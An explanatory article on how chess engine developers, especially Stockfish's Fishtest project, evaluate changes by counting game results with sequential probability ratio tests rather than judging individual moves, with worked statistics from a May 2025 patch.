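# Evaluating systems by statistical outcomes instead of inspecting their decisions

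## Why do chess engine developers count results instead of judging moves?

Outcome-based evaluation judges a system by its final results, such as games won or tasks completed. Process-based evaluation judges the decisions, steps or reasoning that led to those results. A hospital can compare the death rates of its surgeons' patients, or it can send a senior surgeon to watch them operate. Developers of AI systems face the same choice, and the development of chess-playing programs, called engines, provides an unusually long and well-recorded trial of the outcome-based method. Developers of the strongest engines accept or reject nearly every change by having the program play thousands of games and counting the points.

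Counting results and judging moves can lead to different verdicts on the same game. A player who leaves the queen where a pawn can take it has blundered, but still scores a full point if the opponent, with four seconds left on the clock, overlooks the capture and goes on to lose. In another game, the same player might find a sound sacrifice that nobody else in the hall had seen, perhaps the best move of the tournament, and then lose in a simple ending an hour later. An observer can therefore learn very little about any one move from one result. Engine developers still count results, a method they adopted after decades of trying to grade the moves.

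### What an engine does and what a patch changes

An engine chooses a move by searching a branching tree of its legal moves, the possible replies, the answers to those replies, and so on. The basic method is called *minimax*. *Computer says no*, a blog post on the chess site Lichess about writing an engine, describes it as picking the move with the highest score for White, assuming Black will then pick the reply that makes that score as low as possible.

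The tree of possible moves grows far too fast for an engine to search it to the end of the game, so at some depth the engine stops and scores the position, usually in hundredths of a pawn. Older engines added up hand-written terms for material, king safety, pawn structure and other features, while current ones mostly use a neural network. To search deeper in the same time, engines also prune, skipping branches that look hopeless. A scoring routine with more chess knowledge runs more slowly, which leaves less time for search. Bolder pruning lets the engine search deeper but occasionally discards the winning move.

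A patch is one proposed change to an engine's code or neural network. It may alter a single number, such as the margin at which the engine stops searching a branch. The patched engine will then play differently in only a few positions, better in some and worse in others. Developers can seldom tell from reading the patch whether the gains outweigh the losses, so they use self-play testing, in which the patched engine plays a match against the current version.

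The Elo scale, which the physicist Arpad Elo devised for human players, turns the score of such a match into a difference in strength. If one player's rating exceeds the other's by *d* points, the player's expected score per game, with a draw counting as half a point, is

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)).

The expected score between two players depends only on the difference between their Elo ratings. A lead of 400 points predicts a score of about 91%, a lead of 100 points about 64%, and a lead of 10 points about 51.4%. Engine developers mostly work on differences at the small end of that range. A patch worth 10 Elo would delight them, and it adds about 14 game points to an even score over a thousand games.

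### Exams for engines

For a long time, developers tested whether a chess program had improved by giving it positions in which strong players agreed on the best move and counting how many of those moves it found within a time limit. This was a fairly pure form of process-based evaluation, since developers scored every decision without playing the game out.

Ivan Bratko and Danny Kopec published the best-known test of move choice in 1982. It has 24 positions. Twelve test tactics, which are short forced sequences that win material or give mate, and twelve test pawn levers, which are advances that break open the opponent's pawn formation. The subject has two minutes per position and names up to four moves in order of preference. According to Kopec's page, *Bratko-Kopec Test*, the right move earns a full point if it is listed first, a half if second, a third if third and a quarter if fourth.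 A table converts the total into a rating.

Scores on the Bratko-Kopec test proved an unreliable guide to playing strength. *The Bratko-Kopec Test Revisited* (Marsland, 1989) compared the 1981 results with those of 21 newer programs. Only a handful beat the score of about 18 achieved by Belle, the leading program of 1981, yet Marsland had no doubt that newer programs with comparable scores were stronger than the old Belle. When his tactical and lever marks are added together, Deep Thought, which won that year's world computer championship, has 17, one point less than a program named AI Chess. Hitech, one of the strongest machines of the day, ties at 16 with Awit'83, whose record in actual play Marsland called "checkered". He thought the top programs could surely be tuned to solve all twelve tactical positions, but he questioned how much average playing strength they would lose.

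Benn and Kopec defended the Bratko-Kopec test in *The Bratko-Kopec Test Recalibrated* (1993). They gave it to six commercial programs, four of which also had ratings on the Swedish list, a ranking based on hundreds of games per program. The test ratings were roughly 170 to 260 points too high, but Benn and Kopec stressed that the order was the same and proposed correcting the ratings by adjusting the conversion table. The similar order only weakly supports the test, because two of the four programs tied on it but were 80 points apart on the Swedish list, and Benn and Kopec acknowledged that programmers might have tuned their engines to the test positions.

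Twenty-four positions is a tiny sample, so the obvious remedy was a bigger test. Dann Corbit and Swaminathan Natarajan began the Strategic Test Suite in 2008. It grew to 1,500 positions on long-term planning, and several reasonable moves in each position earned graded credit of up to ten points. Posting as swami in *STS*, Natarajan shared the results of about 50 engines on the first eight parts, and another forum member compared them with three rating lists. The total scores correlated with the ratings at 0.72 to 0.75, which leaves almost half of the variation in strength unexplained. The engine Pharaon outscored Bison on all eight parts, though Bison's rating was almost 100 points higher. Natarajan considered this a rare exception and blamed an outdated version of Bison, which may be right.

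Adam Hair, who ran many engine tournaments, found the same spread in another suite of more than 1,500 positions. In Blass's thread, *building a good test suite to predict the rating of engines*, Hair reported that results on the suite had a clear positive correlation with strength and a standard deviation of 150 Elo. He still thought that a varied set of 10,000 positions or more could track one engine's progress. Another developer in the thread had such a set, with about 150,000 positions, and found that small improvements nearly always showed up on it. But he made little use of it because, he said, it had the same margins of error as matches and could not test how an engine manages its time.

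### Worst moves

Sample size was not the only problem with these tests. They give a mark for the best move and nothing for any other, so a slightly passive move scores the same as dropping a rook. Matthew Lai, a programmer who later worked on DeepMind's AlphaZero, describes an example in *More details from test suites*, written under the name matthewlai. He forgot a minus sign in his new engine's pruning code, which made the program discard moves more or less at random. It solved more test problems, but its playing strength fell by at least 500 Elo, which by the formula means scoring about 5% against the version without the bug. Random pruning had let the engine search deeper, and in the test positions the extra depth found more answers by luck than the blunders lost.

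Blunders decide chess games. In a 2015 lecture, Tord Romstad, a founder of Stockfish, the strongest open-source engine, said that a player's practical strength depends mainly on the quality of its worst moves, rather than its best or average ones. The Chessprogramming wiki's *Playing Strength* page records this as the Worst Moves Observation. It is plausible because an engine with a 1% chance of a losing blunder on each move will make at least one in about 45% of 60-move games, however well it plays otherwise. Marsland had ended his paper with a similar suggestion, that the moves a program proposes when it misses the best one may be a better guide to its strength than the number of best moves it finds.

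An engine can also solve fewer test problems than its rival and still beat it in games. Leela Chess Zero uses a neural network that learned by playing itself. In the forum thread *STS rating v13.1 for Lc0 0.21.2 with nodes = 1*, one tester gave a version of Leela 145 tactical problems. With ten seconds for each on a strong graphics card, it solved 105, fewer than the conventional engine Komodo solved in milliseconds. Leela then beat Komodo soundly in games on the same computer.

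As a remedy, Lai had Stockfish score every legal move in 500 random positions from master games, then penalized each engine by the difference in score between its move and the best one. Blunders lose points on this test, and the weaker engines he tried mostly did worse on it. Stockfish came first, but as Lai pointed out, the test used Stockfish's own scores as the standard. Jon Dart, who wrote the engine Arasan, replied that he had spent years tuning for more solved positions and now considered it "largely wasted effort".

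### The argument of 2008

The alternative to judging moves was to play games, but few developers knew how many they needed. In the summer of 2008, Robert Hyatt, a computer scientist in Alabama who wrote the engine Crafty, posted *more on engine testing* under the name bob on TalkChess, the main forum for engine programmers. He described four matches of 800 games each, played by one version of Crafty against five opponents from 40 starting positions. Crafty's rating came out at −18, −17, −12 and −33, with a margin of 18 points either way. Hyatt asked readers to imagine that each match had tested a slightly different version, and to pick the best. A developer who trusted these results would have seen a gain or loss of up to 21 points in an identical program, and many developers were relying on far fewer games.

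H. G. Muller, another engine author, countered that the four results agreed within their stated error and that small differences are harder to measure than large ones. The result of a single game has a standard deviation of about 0.4 points, which grows to roughly 13 points over a thousand games. That is about the same as the 14-point surplus that a gain of 10 Elo would bring. A developer has to play four times as many games to halve the error.

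Muller objected to the rest of Hyatt's data. Hyatt had also run two matches of 25,000 games each, again with identical programs, and Crafty scored +2 in one and −19 in the other, with a margin of error of only 4 points. Muller put the odds of such a gap by chance at about two in a billion. He wrote that either the set-up was broken or Hyatt had picked an extreme pair of results from a large collection. Hyatt rejected both explanations and called the results typical.

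Karl Juhnke, whose analysis Muller went through in *New testing thread*, found a real fault in the design, which was that Hyatt kept reusing the same 40 starting positions. Juhnke described a hypothetical case in which each position always produces the same result and the first 40 games end 23 to 17. After a thousand repetitions the score is 23,000 to 17,000, which looks overwhelming but contains no more information than the first 40 games. The true standard deviation stays at 7.9% of the score, about 55 Elo, however long the match goes on. Rating software that treats the games as independent will report error margins that are much too narrow.

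Uri Blass, a regular on the forum, objected that this explained why the test was poor but not why two runs of it disagreed, since shared positions ought to make the runs more alike. He seems to have been right. In remarks that Dirt quoted in *YATT.... (Yet Another Testing Thread)*, Hyatt confirmed that the strange swings stopped after he moved to almost 4,000 starting positions, but he and Blass were still arguing over the cause. The following year, in *A question on testing methodology*, a thread begun by Apostol, Hyatt posted figures that show why he needed so many games. He was trying to detect changes of 3 to 5 Elo, and his margin of error was 16 or 17 Elo after 1,040 games and 3 or 4 Elo after 40,000.

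Others in the 2008 argument thought the whole approach was wrong. In *more on engine testing*, krazyken wrote that developers should become "less obsessed with ELO points", look through the games their program lost, work out what had gone wrong, and fix it. A chess coach works this way, and it was also the only practical method for somebody with one computer at home. Hyatt replied that he could not count how often he had added something he was sure would help, "only to find out later than it was worse".

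Hyatt had the stronger argument, though on a narrower point than he may have wanted. Reading lost games is a good way to find something to fix, but the fix also changes the engine's play in thousands of positions that nobody looked at. Developers have to play many games to learn whether it does more good than harm, and in 2008 hardly anybody had enough computers to do that.

### Fishtest

Gary Linscott was also short of machines. Only systematic testing could further improve his engine, GarboChess, but he recalls in *Personal Projects* that he would have five ideas and enough machines to test one. He also "hated babysitting" the tests. So he stopped work on GarboChess, wrote Fishtest, a system that hands out test games to volunteers' computers, and turned to improving Stockfish. He announced the trial version of Fishtest in March 2013.

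When a developer submits a patch, according to Fishtest's documentation, a program on each volunteer's computer downloads the source code of both the patched and the current Stockfish. It also downloads an opening book, the set of starting positions for the test games. The program compiles both engines, plays a batch of games in the background and sends back the results. Fishtest uses a sequential probability ratio test to end each match once the evidence for or against the patch is strong enough.

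Linscott soon reported up to six computers at work and more than 400,000 games played. Marco Costalba, who then maintained Stockfish, wrote in the same thread that outsiders could now see which ideas had worked and which had failed, at a time when most engine authors kept even their code secret. Robert Houdart, who wrote the rival engine Houdini, was less enthusiastic. He called massive testing "a necessary evil" and said that anyone could play 100,000 games a day on a couple of cheap servers, but somebody still had to think of improvements to test. Hair, in *Beta for Stockfish distributed testing*, agreed that large-scale testing can filter ideas but cannot supply them. Linscott did not dispute this, as his aim was to take the labour out of running the games.

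Hair's *SF Progression since Fishtest inception* describes a tournament of 57 versions of Stockfish, about one for each month, in which every version played 100 games against each of the others on the same type of processor. Stockfish 8, released in November 2016, was about 490 Elo stronger than the version of December 2012. All the opponents were versions of Stockfish, so the figure does not show how much the engine had improved against other opponents. Nor does it prove that Fishtest, the volunteer testing network, caused the improvement, because Komodo and Houdini, whose developers tested privately, had kept almost level with Stockfish over the same years. All three engines were tested on a large scale, and Hair wrote that building a strong engine had become "an engineering process".

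The Stockfish team estimated that version 14, released in 2021, was at least 400 Elo stronger than version 7, a top engine of 2016. For version 15, released in 2022, the team tested nearly 13,000 changes and kept the best 200. Volunteers ran roughly a billion games in a year.

That is one change in 65. The 13,000 surely include many variants of the same idea, so the ratio overstates how often the developers guess wrong. Even so, they knew the program intimately and thought each change worth trying. Part of the reason they guess wrong is that the gains are so small. Version 15 was 36 Elo stronger than version 14, an average of less than a fifth of a point for each of the 200 changes. Nobody could see an effect of that size by watching the engine play.

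### When the reviewer is the weaker player

Chess engine developers count results because judging an engine's moves reliably would require reviewers who play better than the engine. A weaker reviewer approves only moves whose reasons they can follow. When the engine and the reviewer disagree, the engine is usually right, but the reviewer marks its move as a mistake. When they agree, the review adds nothing. A developer who kept only the changes that such a reviewer liked would throw out many improvements and hold the engine near the reviewer's own level. Counting results takes a billion games a year and uses far more electricity than a panel of grandmasters would, but the person who counts needs to know only the rules and the score.

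Engines are also poor judges of moves by stronger engines. The site rebel13.nl declared the Strategic Test Suite completely outdated in 2022, because its answers came from the analysis of 2008 engines and the best engines had since become about 500 Elo stronger. At that gap, the older engines would score about 5% against the newer ones. Signs of bias had appeared well before that. Naum 4 did clearly better on the suite than Stockfish 1.6, and one forum member in swami's thread suspected that this was because Naum had helped to check the positions.

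The best-known example of a good move that experts did not understand comes from Go. In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program by Google DeepMind, played a five-game match in Seoul against Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest players. On move 37 of the second game, AlphaGo put a stone on the fifth line from the edge, next to one of Lee's. Players had long believed that playing so far from the edge that early gives the opponent too much safe territory along the side. Michael Redmond, a top-ranked professional commentating in English, said he could not tell whether the move was good or bad. His co-commentator thought it was a mistake. Fan Hui, the European champion, who had lost to AlphaGo a few months earlier, at first found it inhuman and then beautiful. Lee thought for more than ten minutes before replying, and he lost the game.

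AlphaGo put the chance that a human player would choose move 37 of its second game against Lee Sedol at one in ten thousand, DeepMind's David Silver told *Wired* after the game. That estimate came from the part of the program that had learned to predict human play. AlphaGo still favoured the move, based on its search and on its own estimates of who was winning, which it had learned to make by playing against itself. A reviewer that imitated human experts as faithfully as possible would have rejected the move.

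One win does not prove that one move was good, just as 800 games were too few for Hyatt to rank his versions of Crafty. AlphaGo's 4–1 match win is better evidence of its strength, as are the 60 games out of 60 that a later version won online against leading professionals the following winter. The program's own estimates of its chances were not a safe substitute for results either. In the fourth game, which Lee won, he played an unexpected move in the centre, and AlphaGo answered it badly on move 79. According to Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, the program still put its chances of winning at about 70% at that point, and the estimate collapsed only around move 87.

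## How does a match decide whether a change is accepted?

Stockfish's developers accept a patch once it passes two matches against the current version, one with fast games and one with slower games, and a maintainer approves the code. Matches have no fixed length. One minor patch from May 2025 took about 209,000 games to pass, and its published results are complete enough to check the calculation by hand.

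### From submission to merge

The contributor FauziAkram submitted the patch under the title "Introducing a depth component to the penalty". It made a penalty in the engine's search depend partly on depth, which is how many moves ahead the engine is searching.

Contributors first copy the Stockfish source code and change it. Each test should contain only one idea, according to *Creating my first test*, Stockfish's guide for newcomers. Contributors then run a built-in benchmark, which counts the positions the engine searches on a fixed task. Most changes to the engine's play alter this count, so it works as a signature of the patched program. They enter the signature and the location of the code in a web form, and the test joins Fishtest's queue.

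In the short test, each engine has 10 seconds for the whole game plus 0.1 seconds per move. If the patch passes, the contributor submits it for the long test, where each engine has 60 seconds plus 0.6 seconds per move. Patches that fail skip the long test, which saves computing time. According to Stockfish's Fishtest FAQ, four short games take one processor core about two minutes, and four long games take about twelve.

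After a change passes both tests, its contributor opens a pull request, a formal proposal to merge the change, and the maintainers review it and can still refuse it. According to the guide, a complicated patch needs a large benefit to be worth having. Stockfish's developers therefore still inspect the code, but not the moves the engine plays.

Under the guide, contributors should also explain why their patch improves the engine. FauziAkram's commit message, reproduced in Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20250513-1847* (2025), contains no explanation, only the title, the results of the two matches, some links and the signature. The maintainers merged the patch on 13 May anyway. Based on Stockfish's estimates of game length, the two matches had used slightly more than a year of computing time on one core, and the gain was about 1 Elo.

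### When to stop

With a fixed number of games, a hopeless patch would use as much computer time as a promising one. A developer watching the match would also be tempted to stop it while the patch is ahead. A worthless patch's score drifts up and down, and at some point it will probably be high enough to look significant. A developer who checks after every game and stops at the first such lead will therefore accept bad patches at a rate far above the nominal error rate.

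The sequential probability ratio test (SPRT), which the statistician Abraham Wald published in 1945, lets the developer check the match after every result. The developer chooses two hypotheses, for example that the patch is worth nothing and that it is worth 2 points. For each new result, the program calculates the result's probability under each hypothesis and divides the second probability by the first. A result with a probability of 51% if the patch is worth 2 points, and 50% if it is worth nothing, gives a ratio of 1.02. The program multiplies these ratios together. A large product is evidence for the patch, and a small one is evidence against it.

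The match ends when the product reaches either of two limits, which depend on the error rates the developer will tolerate. Let α be the chance of accepting a patch that is worth only the lower value, and β the chance of rejecting one that is worth the higher value. The match ends in acceptance when the product reaches (1 − β)/α and in rejection when it falls to β/(1 − α). Fishtest sets both error rates at 5%, so the limits are 0.95/0.05 = 19 and 1/19. Auditors can use the same formulas to decide whether a set of accounts contains too much error, as in *Inferring About the Average Value of Audit Errors from Sequential Ratio Tests*.

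Adding logarithms is easier than multiplying thousands of ratios, so programs keep a running total of the logarithms, called the log-likelihood ratio (LLR). Since ln 19 is 2.94, a Fishtest match ends when the LLR reaches 2.94 or −2.94.

When a sequence of results crosses the limit for acceptance, it is about 19 times as probable for a patch of the higher value as for one of the lower value. Since this is true of every sequence that ends in acceptance, the total probability of acceptance is also about 19 times as high, and 19 is exactly the ratio of 95% to 5%. This holds for a match of any length, so developers can check the score as often as they like, provided that only the limits end the match. Under Stockfish's guidelines, contributors should never stop a standard test themselves unless they find a critical bug very early on.

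Stopping early also saves games. Steinhilber (2023), in *Sequential t-Test*, cites sample size reductions of 50% or more from sequential methods. Wald's test has the smallest average sample size of any test with the same error rates when one of the two hypotheses is exactly true.

### Pairs of games

Fishtest plays its games in pairs. Both games in a pair start from the same opening-book position, and the engines swap colours for the second game. If the position favours White, each engine gets the advantage once.

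The patched engine can score 0, ½, 1, 1½ or 2 points from a pair of games, and Fishtest counts how often each score occurs. Two draws count as 1 point, as do a win and a loss. Stockfish's *Statistical Methods and Algorithms in Fishtest* calls this the pentanomial model and says it is substantially more efficient than the older practice of counting wins, draws and losses.

Counting games in pairs reduces the number needed because the opening affects both games. If it gives White a large advantage and White wins twice, each player has won once, and the pair would probably end level again. Counting the two games separately makes the results look more variable than they are. A developer who treats the games as independent will therefore overestimate the role of chance and play more of them than necessary.

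Early in 2019, a developer posting as Michel measured the correlation in Fishtest's own games. In *Fixed nodes games and the pentanomial model*, Michel (2019) reported that it was "real and quite strong" and lowered the variance by about 15%. Kai Laskos, another forum regular, had found a 17% reduction in a run of 400 games in which the engines searched a fixed number of positions per move.

Michel was not sure that the openings were responsible, because two nearly identical engines might play similar games from the same position. If so, the effect should weaken as the engines become less alike, but Laskos found the same 12% reduction between successive versions of Stockfish as between two distant ones. Michel also calculated that the unevenness of the openings would need a standard deviation of 81 Elo to explain the correlation. Laskos then played 100 fast games from each of 100 positions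 in the book and found a spread of about 70 Elo after allowing for chance. Both figures are rough, but they are close enough to make the openings the likelier cause.

That book had 40,456 positions, about a thousand times as many as Hyatt was using in 2008, so the repetition that had undermined Hyatt's error margins is much less of a problem.

### Normalized Elo

Fishtest's hypotheses are in normalized Elo, a measure Michel devised. An ordinary Elo difference depends only on the average score, but the number of games needed to detect it also depends on how much the results vary. If nine games in ten are draws, the results vary little, so it takes fewer games to detect a small lead than in a match full of wins and losses.

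Normalized Elo therefore divides the score margin by its spread. If *s* is the average score per game and σ is the standard deviation of a single game's result, then

normalized Elo = (s − 0.5)/σ × 800/ln 10.

The factor 800/ln 10, about 347, makes small differences equal in normalized and ordinary Elo when there are no draws. With draws, the scales differ. From balanced openings, 5 points of normalized Elo correspond to about 3.5 points of ordinary Elo if half the games are drawn, and to about 1.6 if 90% are.

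Laskos noted in *Problem with Normalized ELO for large ELO span* that the number of games a test requires is inversely proportional to the square of the normalized Elo, so a patch with twice the normalized Elo needs a quarter of the games. Laskos also asked whether the measure could serve as a rating scale, which would require the difference between engines 1 and 2 plus the difference between engines 2 and 3 to equal the difference between engines 1 and 3. Fishtest doesn't need this property because it only ever compares two engines at a time.

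Fishtest's short test uses hypotheses of 0 and 2 points of normalized Elo, written [0, 2], and its long test uses [0.5, 2.5]. In recent matches, 2 points of normalized Elo have equaled about 1 point of ordinary Elo.

Wald's test requires the exact probability of every result under each hypothesis. Saying that a change is "worth 2 points" does not determine those probabilities, because many different mixtures of the five pair results amount to 2 points, some with more level pairs than others. Fishtest therefore uses the generalized SPRT. For each hypothesis, the program finds the five probabilities that best fit the results so far while still giving the required normalized Elo, and it compares the two fits. The generalized SPRT matches the ordinary one only as the error rates approach zero. Fishtest's developers have checked many of their formulas by simulation.

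### The patch of 13 May 2025

The short test of FauziAkram's patch lasted 31,648 games, or 15,824 pairs. The patched engine scored 0 points in 78 pairs, ½ in 3,596, 1 in 8,182, 1½ in 3,876 and 2 in 92.

If each pair's score is divided by two, to give an average per game, the mean over all pairs is 0.504866 and the standard deviation is 0.17937. The margin over an even score, measured in standard deviations, is

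t = 0.004866 / 0.17937 = 0.02713.

The hypotheses must be in the same units. A bound *b* in normalized Elo becomes b × √2 × ln 10 / 800. The formula includes √2 because normalized Elo refers to single games, and the spread of the average of two games is √2 times smaller. The bounds 0 and 2 become t₀ = 0 and t₁ = 0.00814.

For differences this small, a simple formula gives the LLR almost exactly. Suppose that the score of a pair follows a bell curve, centred on t₀ under one hypothesis and on t₁ under the other. The logarithm of the ratio of the two curves at a result *x* is then (t₁ − t₀) × (x − (t₀ + t₁)/2), and adding this up over N pairs gives

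LLR ≈ N (t₁ − t₀) (t − (t₀ + t₁)/2).

For this patch, the LLR is 15,824 × 0.00814 × (0.02713 − 0.00407) = 2.97, the value Fishtest reported. The patch had won only 308 more games than it had lost, but its LLR had passed 2.94, so the match ended and the patch went on to the long test.

| | Short test | Long test |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs | 15,824 | 88,860 |
| Pairs scoring 0, ½, 1, 1½, 2 | 78, 3,596, 8,182, 3,876, 92 | 91, 19,130, 49,813, 19,736, 90 |
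| Average score per game | 0.504866 | 0.501699 |
| Standard deviation | 0.17937 | 0.16686 |
| Bounds | [0, 2] | [0.5, 2.5] |
| LLR | 2.97 | 2.95 |
| Measured normalized Elo | 6.7 | 2.5 |
| Measured ordinary Elo | +3.38 | +1.18 |

*Stockfish*, a forum thread that collects the engine's commit messages, lists the patch's measured gain as 3.38 Elo in the fast match and 1.18 in the slow one. The usual 95% margins are about 1.9 Elo for the fast match and 0.8 for the slow one, so chance alone could nearly explain the gap. Matches that end because a patch is ahead also tend to overstate its value. An SPRT shows which of two hypotheses fits the results better, but it is a poor way to measure a patch's value.

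The patch passed its short test quickly. A fixed-length match that could distinguish a gain of 0 from a gain of 2 points of normalized Elo with the same error rates would need about 327,000 games. The SPRT needs about 160,000 on average when the true gain is exactly 0 or 2, and about 262,000 when it is 1, the hardest case. A clearly bad patch fails much sooner, after about 36,000 games on average if it weakens the engine by 4 points.

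Individual matches vary widely around these averages. In April 2025, a set of retuned parameters passed a match after only 12,800 very slow games. At the other extreme, Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20260810-1301* (2026) records a patch whose test took 480,448 fast games. The patch only made the program fetch some data from memory earlier, which saved about 1% of the running time on one type of processor, half of that on another and nothing on a third. Its measured value was 1.4 points, which is between the two hypotheses, where evidence builds up most slowly.

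Testing a weaker engine can take far fewer games, since its patches tend to bring larger gains. Chessprogramming Wiki's *Sequential Probability Ratio Test* recommends bounds of [0, 5] for engines outside the top 30 and [0, 10] for engines outside the top 200. A test with bounds five times as far apart takes only a twenty-fifth of the games.

These calculations assume that each of the five pair results has the same probability on every volunteer's computer. An overloaded machine might make one engine run out of time more often than the other. Fishtest therefore applies a chi-squared test, which compares each computer's counts of the five results with the counts expected from the match as a whole. It displays the deviation in green, yellow or red, and a computer that is often red is a cause for concern. Muller had to argue from published totals that something might be wrong with Hyatt's set-up,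 whereas Fishtest's developers can see which machine to suspect. The test cannot detect a fault that affects all the machines equally.

### Unbalanced openings

Two strong engines that start from an even position will draw most of their games, so a slightly better move usually doesn't change the result. Fishtest's developers therefore choose openings in which one side has a clear advantage and the position is close to the border between a draw and a win. From there, a slightly better move is more likely to turn a draw into a win, or a loss into a draw.

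An opening can also be too one-sided. If White is certain to win, each engine wins its game as White, and the pair gives no information about which engine is stronger.

The long test of the May patch shows how the openings and the pairing work together. Just under half of the games were draws. Each engine won one game in 25,608 of the 88,860 pairs, as calculated from the counts of wins, draws and losses, presumably mostly because the same side of the opening won both times. Fishtest counts results by pair, so those wins don't add to the noise. The variance was 56% lower than for independent games with the same results, compared with the 15% reduction Michel had found for the older book.

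Stockfish's developers compare opening books by having the engine play itself with unequal thinking time, and suggest about 60,000 games with a time difference of 30%. Since the strength difference is the same whichever book they use, the book that gives the higher normalized Elo is better. The computing time a test needs is proportional to the length of a game divided by the square of the normalized Elo. In their FAQ, the developers call unbalanced books "definitely better" for testing engines by this measure. They also warn against using an older version as the opponent, because they selected the current version's patches with the current book, so the comparison would favour that book.

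### What gets through

A patch's chance of passing depends on its true value, which nobody knows. If that value is θ in normalized Elo and the bounds are b₀ and b₁, the chance is approximately

1 / (1 + 19^h), where h = (b₀ + b₁ − 2θ) / (b₁ − b₀).

The formula comes from treating the LLR as a random walk that stops at either of two barriers. For this value of h, the average of e^(h × LLR) stays at 1 throughout the match. At the end, the LLR is ln 19 with probability *p* and −ln 19 otherwise, so p × 19^h + (1 − p) × 19^(−h) = 1. Solving for *p* gives the formula.

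| True normalized Elo | Passes short test [0, 2] | Passes long test [0.5, 2.5] | Passes both |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.3% | 0.06% | 0.0002% |
| 0 | 5% | 1.2% | 0.06% |
| 1 | 50% | 19% | 9% |
| 2 | 95% | 81% | 77% |
| 3 | 99.7% | 98.8% | 98.5% |

The long test rejects most of the worthless patches that pass the short test. Of the nearly 13,000 changes tested for Stockfish 15, the team accepted 200. If every tested change had been worthless, about 650 would have passed a short test with these bounds, but only about eight would have passed both tests.

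The tests also reject many small improvements. A patch worth 1 point of normalized Elo, or about half a point of ordinary Elo, fails more than nine times in ten. This fits the aim stated in Stockfish's guide, which is to merge only patches that almost surely work and to avoid needless complexity. Contributors may combine two small tweaks that narrowly failed and retest them together.

Trying several versions of a worthless idea makes it more likely that one will pass by chance. With five independent versions, there is a 23% chance that at least one passes the short test, but only a 0.3% chance that one passes both tests. Stockfish's developers ask contributors to stop after four or five tries.

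A patch's true value often differs between the two speeds, although the last column of the table assumes it is the same. Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20251122-0656* (2025) records a change that failed the short test, with a measured loss of 0.3 Elo, but gained 2.6 Elo in the long test. It gained 4.0 with still slower games and 7.2 when the engine could also use several processor cores. These estimates are uncertain, but the trend is clear. Under the standard order, the change would have been dropped after the short test.

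Under Stockfish's guide, a contributor who expects a patch to do better with more thinking time may be able to test it at 180 seconds plus 1.8 seconds per move, or with eight processor threads. The maintainers will accept a loss in fast games for such a patch. The parameter changes in Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20260510-0949* (2026) passed two matches with very slow games but measured at −1.5 ± 1.5 Elo in a separate match at the fast speed.

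### Simplifications

A program that only gains code becomes hard to understand and change, so Stockfish's developers make it easier to remove code than to add it. A simplification has to pass a short and a long test with bounds of [−1.75, 0.25]. Passing both is evidence that the engine has not become noticeably weaker.

By the same formula, a removal that doesn't affect strength has a 90% chance of passing each test and an 81% chance of passing both. One that reduces strength by 1 point of normalized Elo still has about a 10% chance of passing both. In April 2025, a simplification titled "Skip 5th continuation history" passed its long test after 485,004 games, although it lost 253 more than it won, a measured drop of 0.18 Elo. The maintainers merged it because they were willing to accept that drop for simpler code.

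The looser bounds would make it easy for weak patches to be accepted. Contributors may also use them for bug fixes and other special cases, but the guide requires advance approval so that the looser test does not become "their preferred toy".

The maintainers sometimes want something other than more wins. Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20260810-1309* (2026) describes a patch meant to help the engine find forced mates. It passed the looser long test with 16 more losses than wins in 253,488 games. The patched engine found 3,155 mates in a collection of 6,554 positions with known mates, up from 3,098, but it found nine fewer in a smaller set of 280. An earlier patch, described in Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20251101-1002* (2025), failed its long test, but the maintainers merged it anyway, apparently because it found 100 more mates in the large collection.

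### AlphaGo Zero's gate

DeepMind used a much cruder match to train AlphaGo Zero, a 2017 successor to AlphaGo that learned Go without any human games. The program improved by playing itself and adjusting its neural network to the results. From time to time, the newest network played 400 games against the best one so far. It replaced that network as the source of training games only if it won more than 55% of the 400 games.

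AlphaGo Zero tested each new network in a 400-game match against its predecessor, and the new network had to win more than 55% of the games to be accepted. The games could not end in a draw, so the standard deviation of the score was 2.5 percentage points. A network no better than its predecessor had about a 2% chance of passing, and one that was 10 Elo stronger had about a 7% chance. Even a network that was 35 Elo stronger, enough to win 55% of its games on average, passed only about half the time. This test would be useless for Stockfish, where patches worth 10 Elo are rare, but it made more sense for AlphaGo Zero because its network was improving in large steps.

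AlphaZero, DeepMind's next program, learned chess and shogi as well as Go, and had no gate. The newest network always produced the training games, even if it was weaker than the previous one. Training was continuous, so later updates could correct a bad one, which is probably why the program still became extremely strong. A bad patch to Stockfish, by contrast, stays in the code until somebody tests its removal.

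## Why do the accepted gains fail to add up?

The measured gains of Stockfish's accepted patches add up to far more than the improvement seen in a direct match between the old and new versions. Uri Blass added up the gains in the forum thread *Stockfish patches* (2019). The published estimates from slow games came to 21 Elo for December 2018 and another 21 for January 2019. In June 2019, after almost five more months of patches, a match of 40,000 games put the current version only 24 Elo ahead of Stockfish 10, which had come out at the end of November 2018. In January 2020, a handful of accepted improvements seemed to have made the engine weaker.

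### Five patches in January 2020

Stockfish 11 came out that month. In the release note, the Stockfish team announced new test bounds meant to catch more improvements, along with a new opening book and the method of counting games in pairs. A patch now had to pass a short test with bounds of −1 and 3 Elo and a long test with bounds of 0 and 2.

Five patches that had passed both tests went into the code in late January. One of them greatly raised the endgame penalty for a trapped rook. *Dev Builds » 20200123-1803* (Vizvezdenec, 2020) explains that the idea came from watching Stockfish lose tournament games after exchanging pieces while one of its rooks was trapped. krazyken had recommended this method in 2008. The patch won 390 more games than it lost in a long test of 88,713 games.

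Then one of the longer matches that the developers periodically play to measure progress showed a loss of strength. The developers tested the removal of each patch in turn as a simplification, with bounds of −1.5 and 0.5 Elo. A maintainer reported the results in the message reverting the patches (VandeVondele, 2020, in *Dev Builds » 20200131-1848*).

| Patch removed | Surplus of wins, short test | Surplus of wins, long test | Gain from removal, long test |
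|---|---|---|---|
| Dynamic complexity | 137 in 38,130 games | 75 in 38,675 games | 0.7 Elo |
| Bonus for best moves on past main lines | 126 in 46,100 | 106 in 16,920 | 2.2 Elo |
| Restricted piece bonus | 63 in 88,328 | 85 in 34,784 | 0.8 Elo |
| History update for pruned captures | 147 in 29,541 | 97 in 22,177 | 1.5 Elo |
| Trapped rook penalty | 158 in 24,476 | 26 in 97,332 | 0.1 Elo |
| All five | – | 115 in 7,829 | 5.1 Elo |

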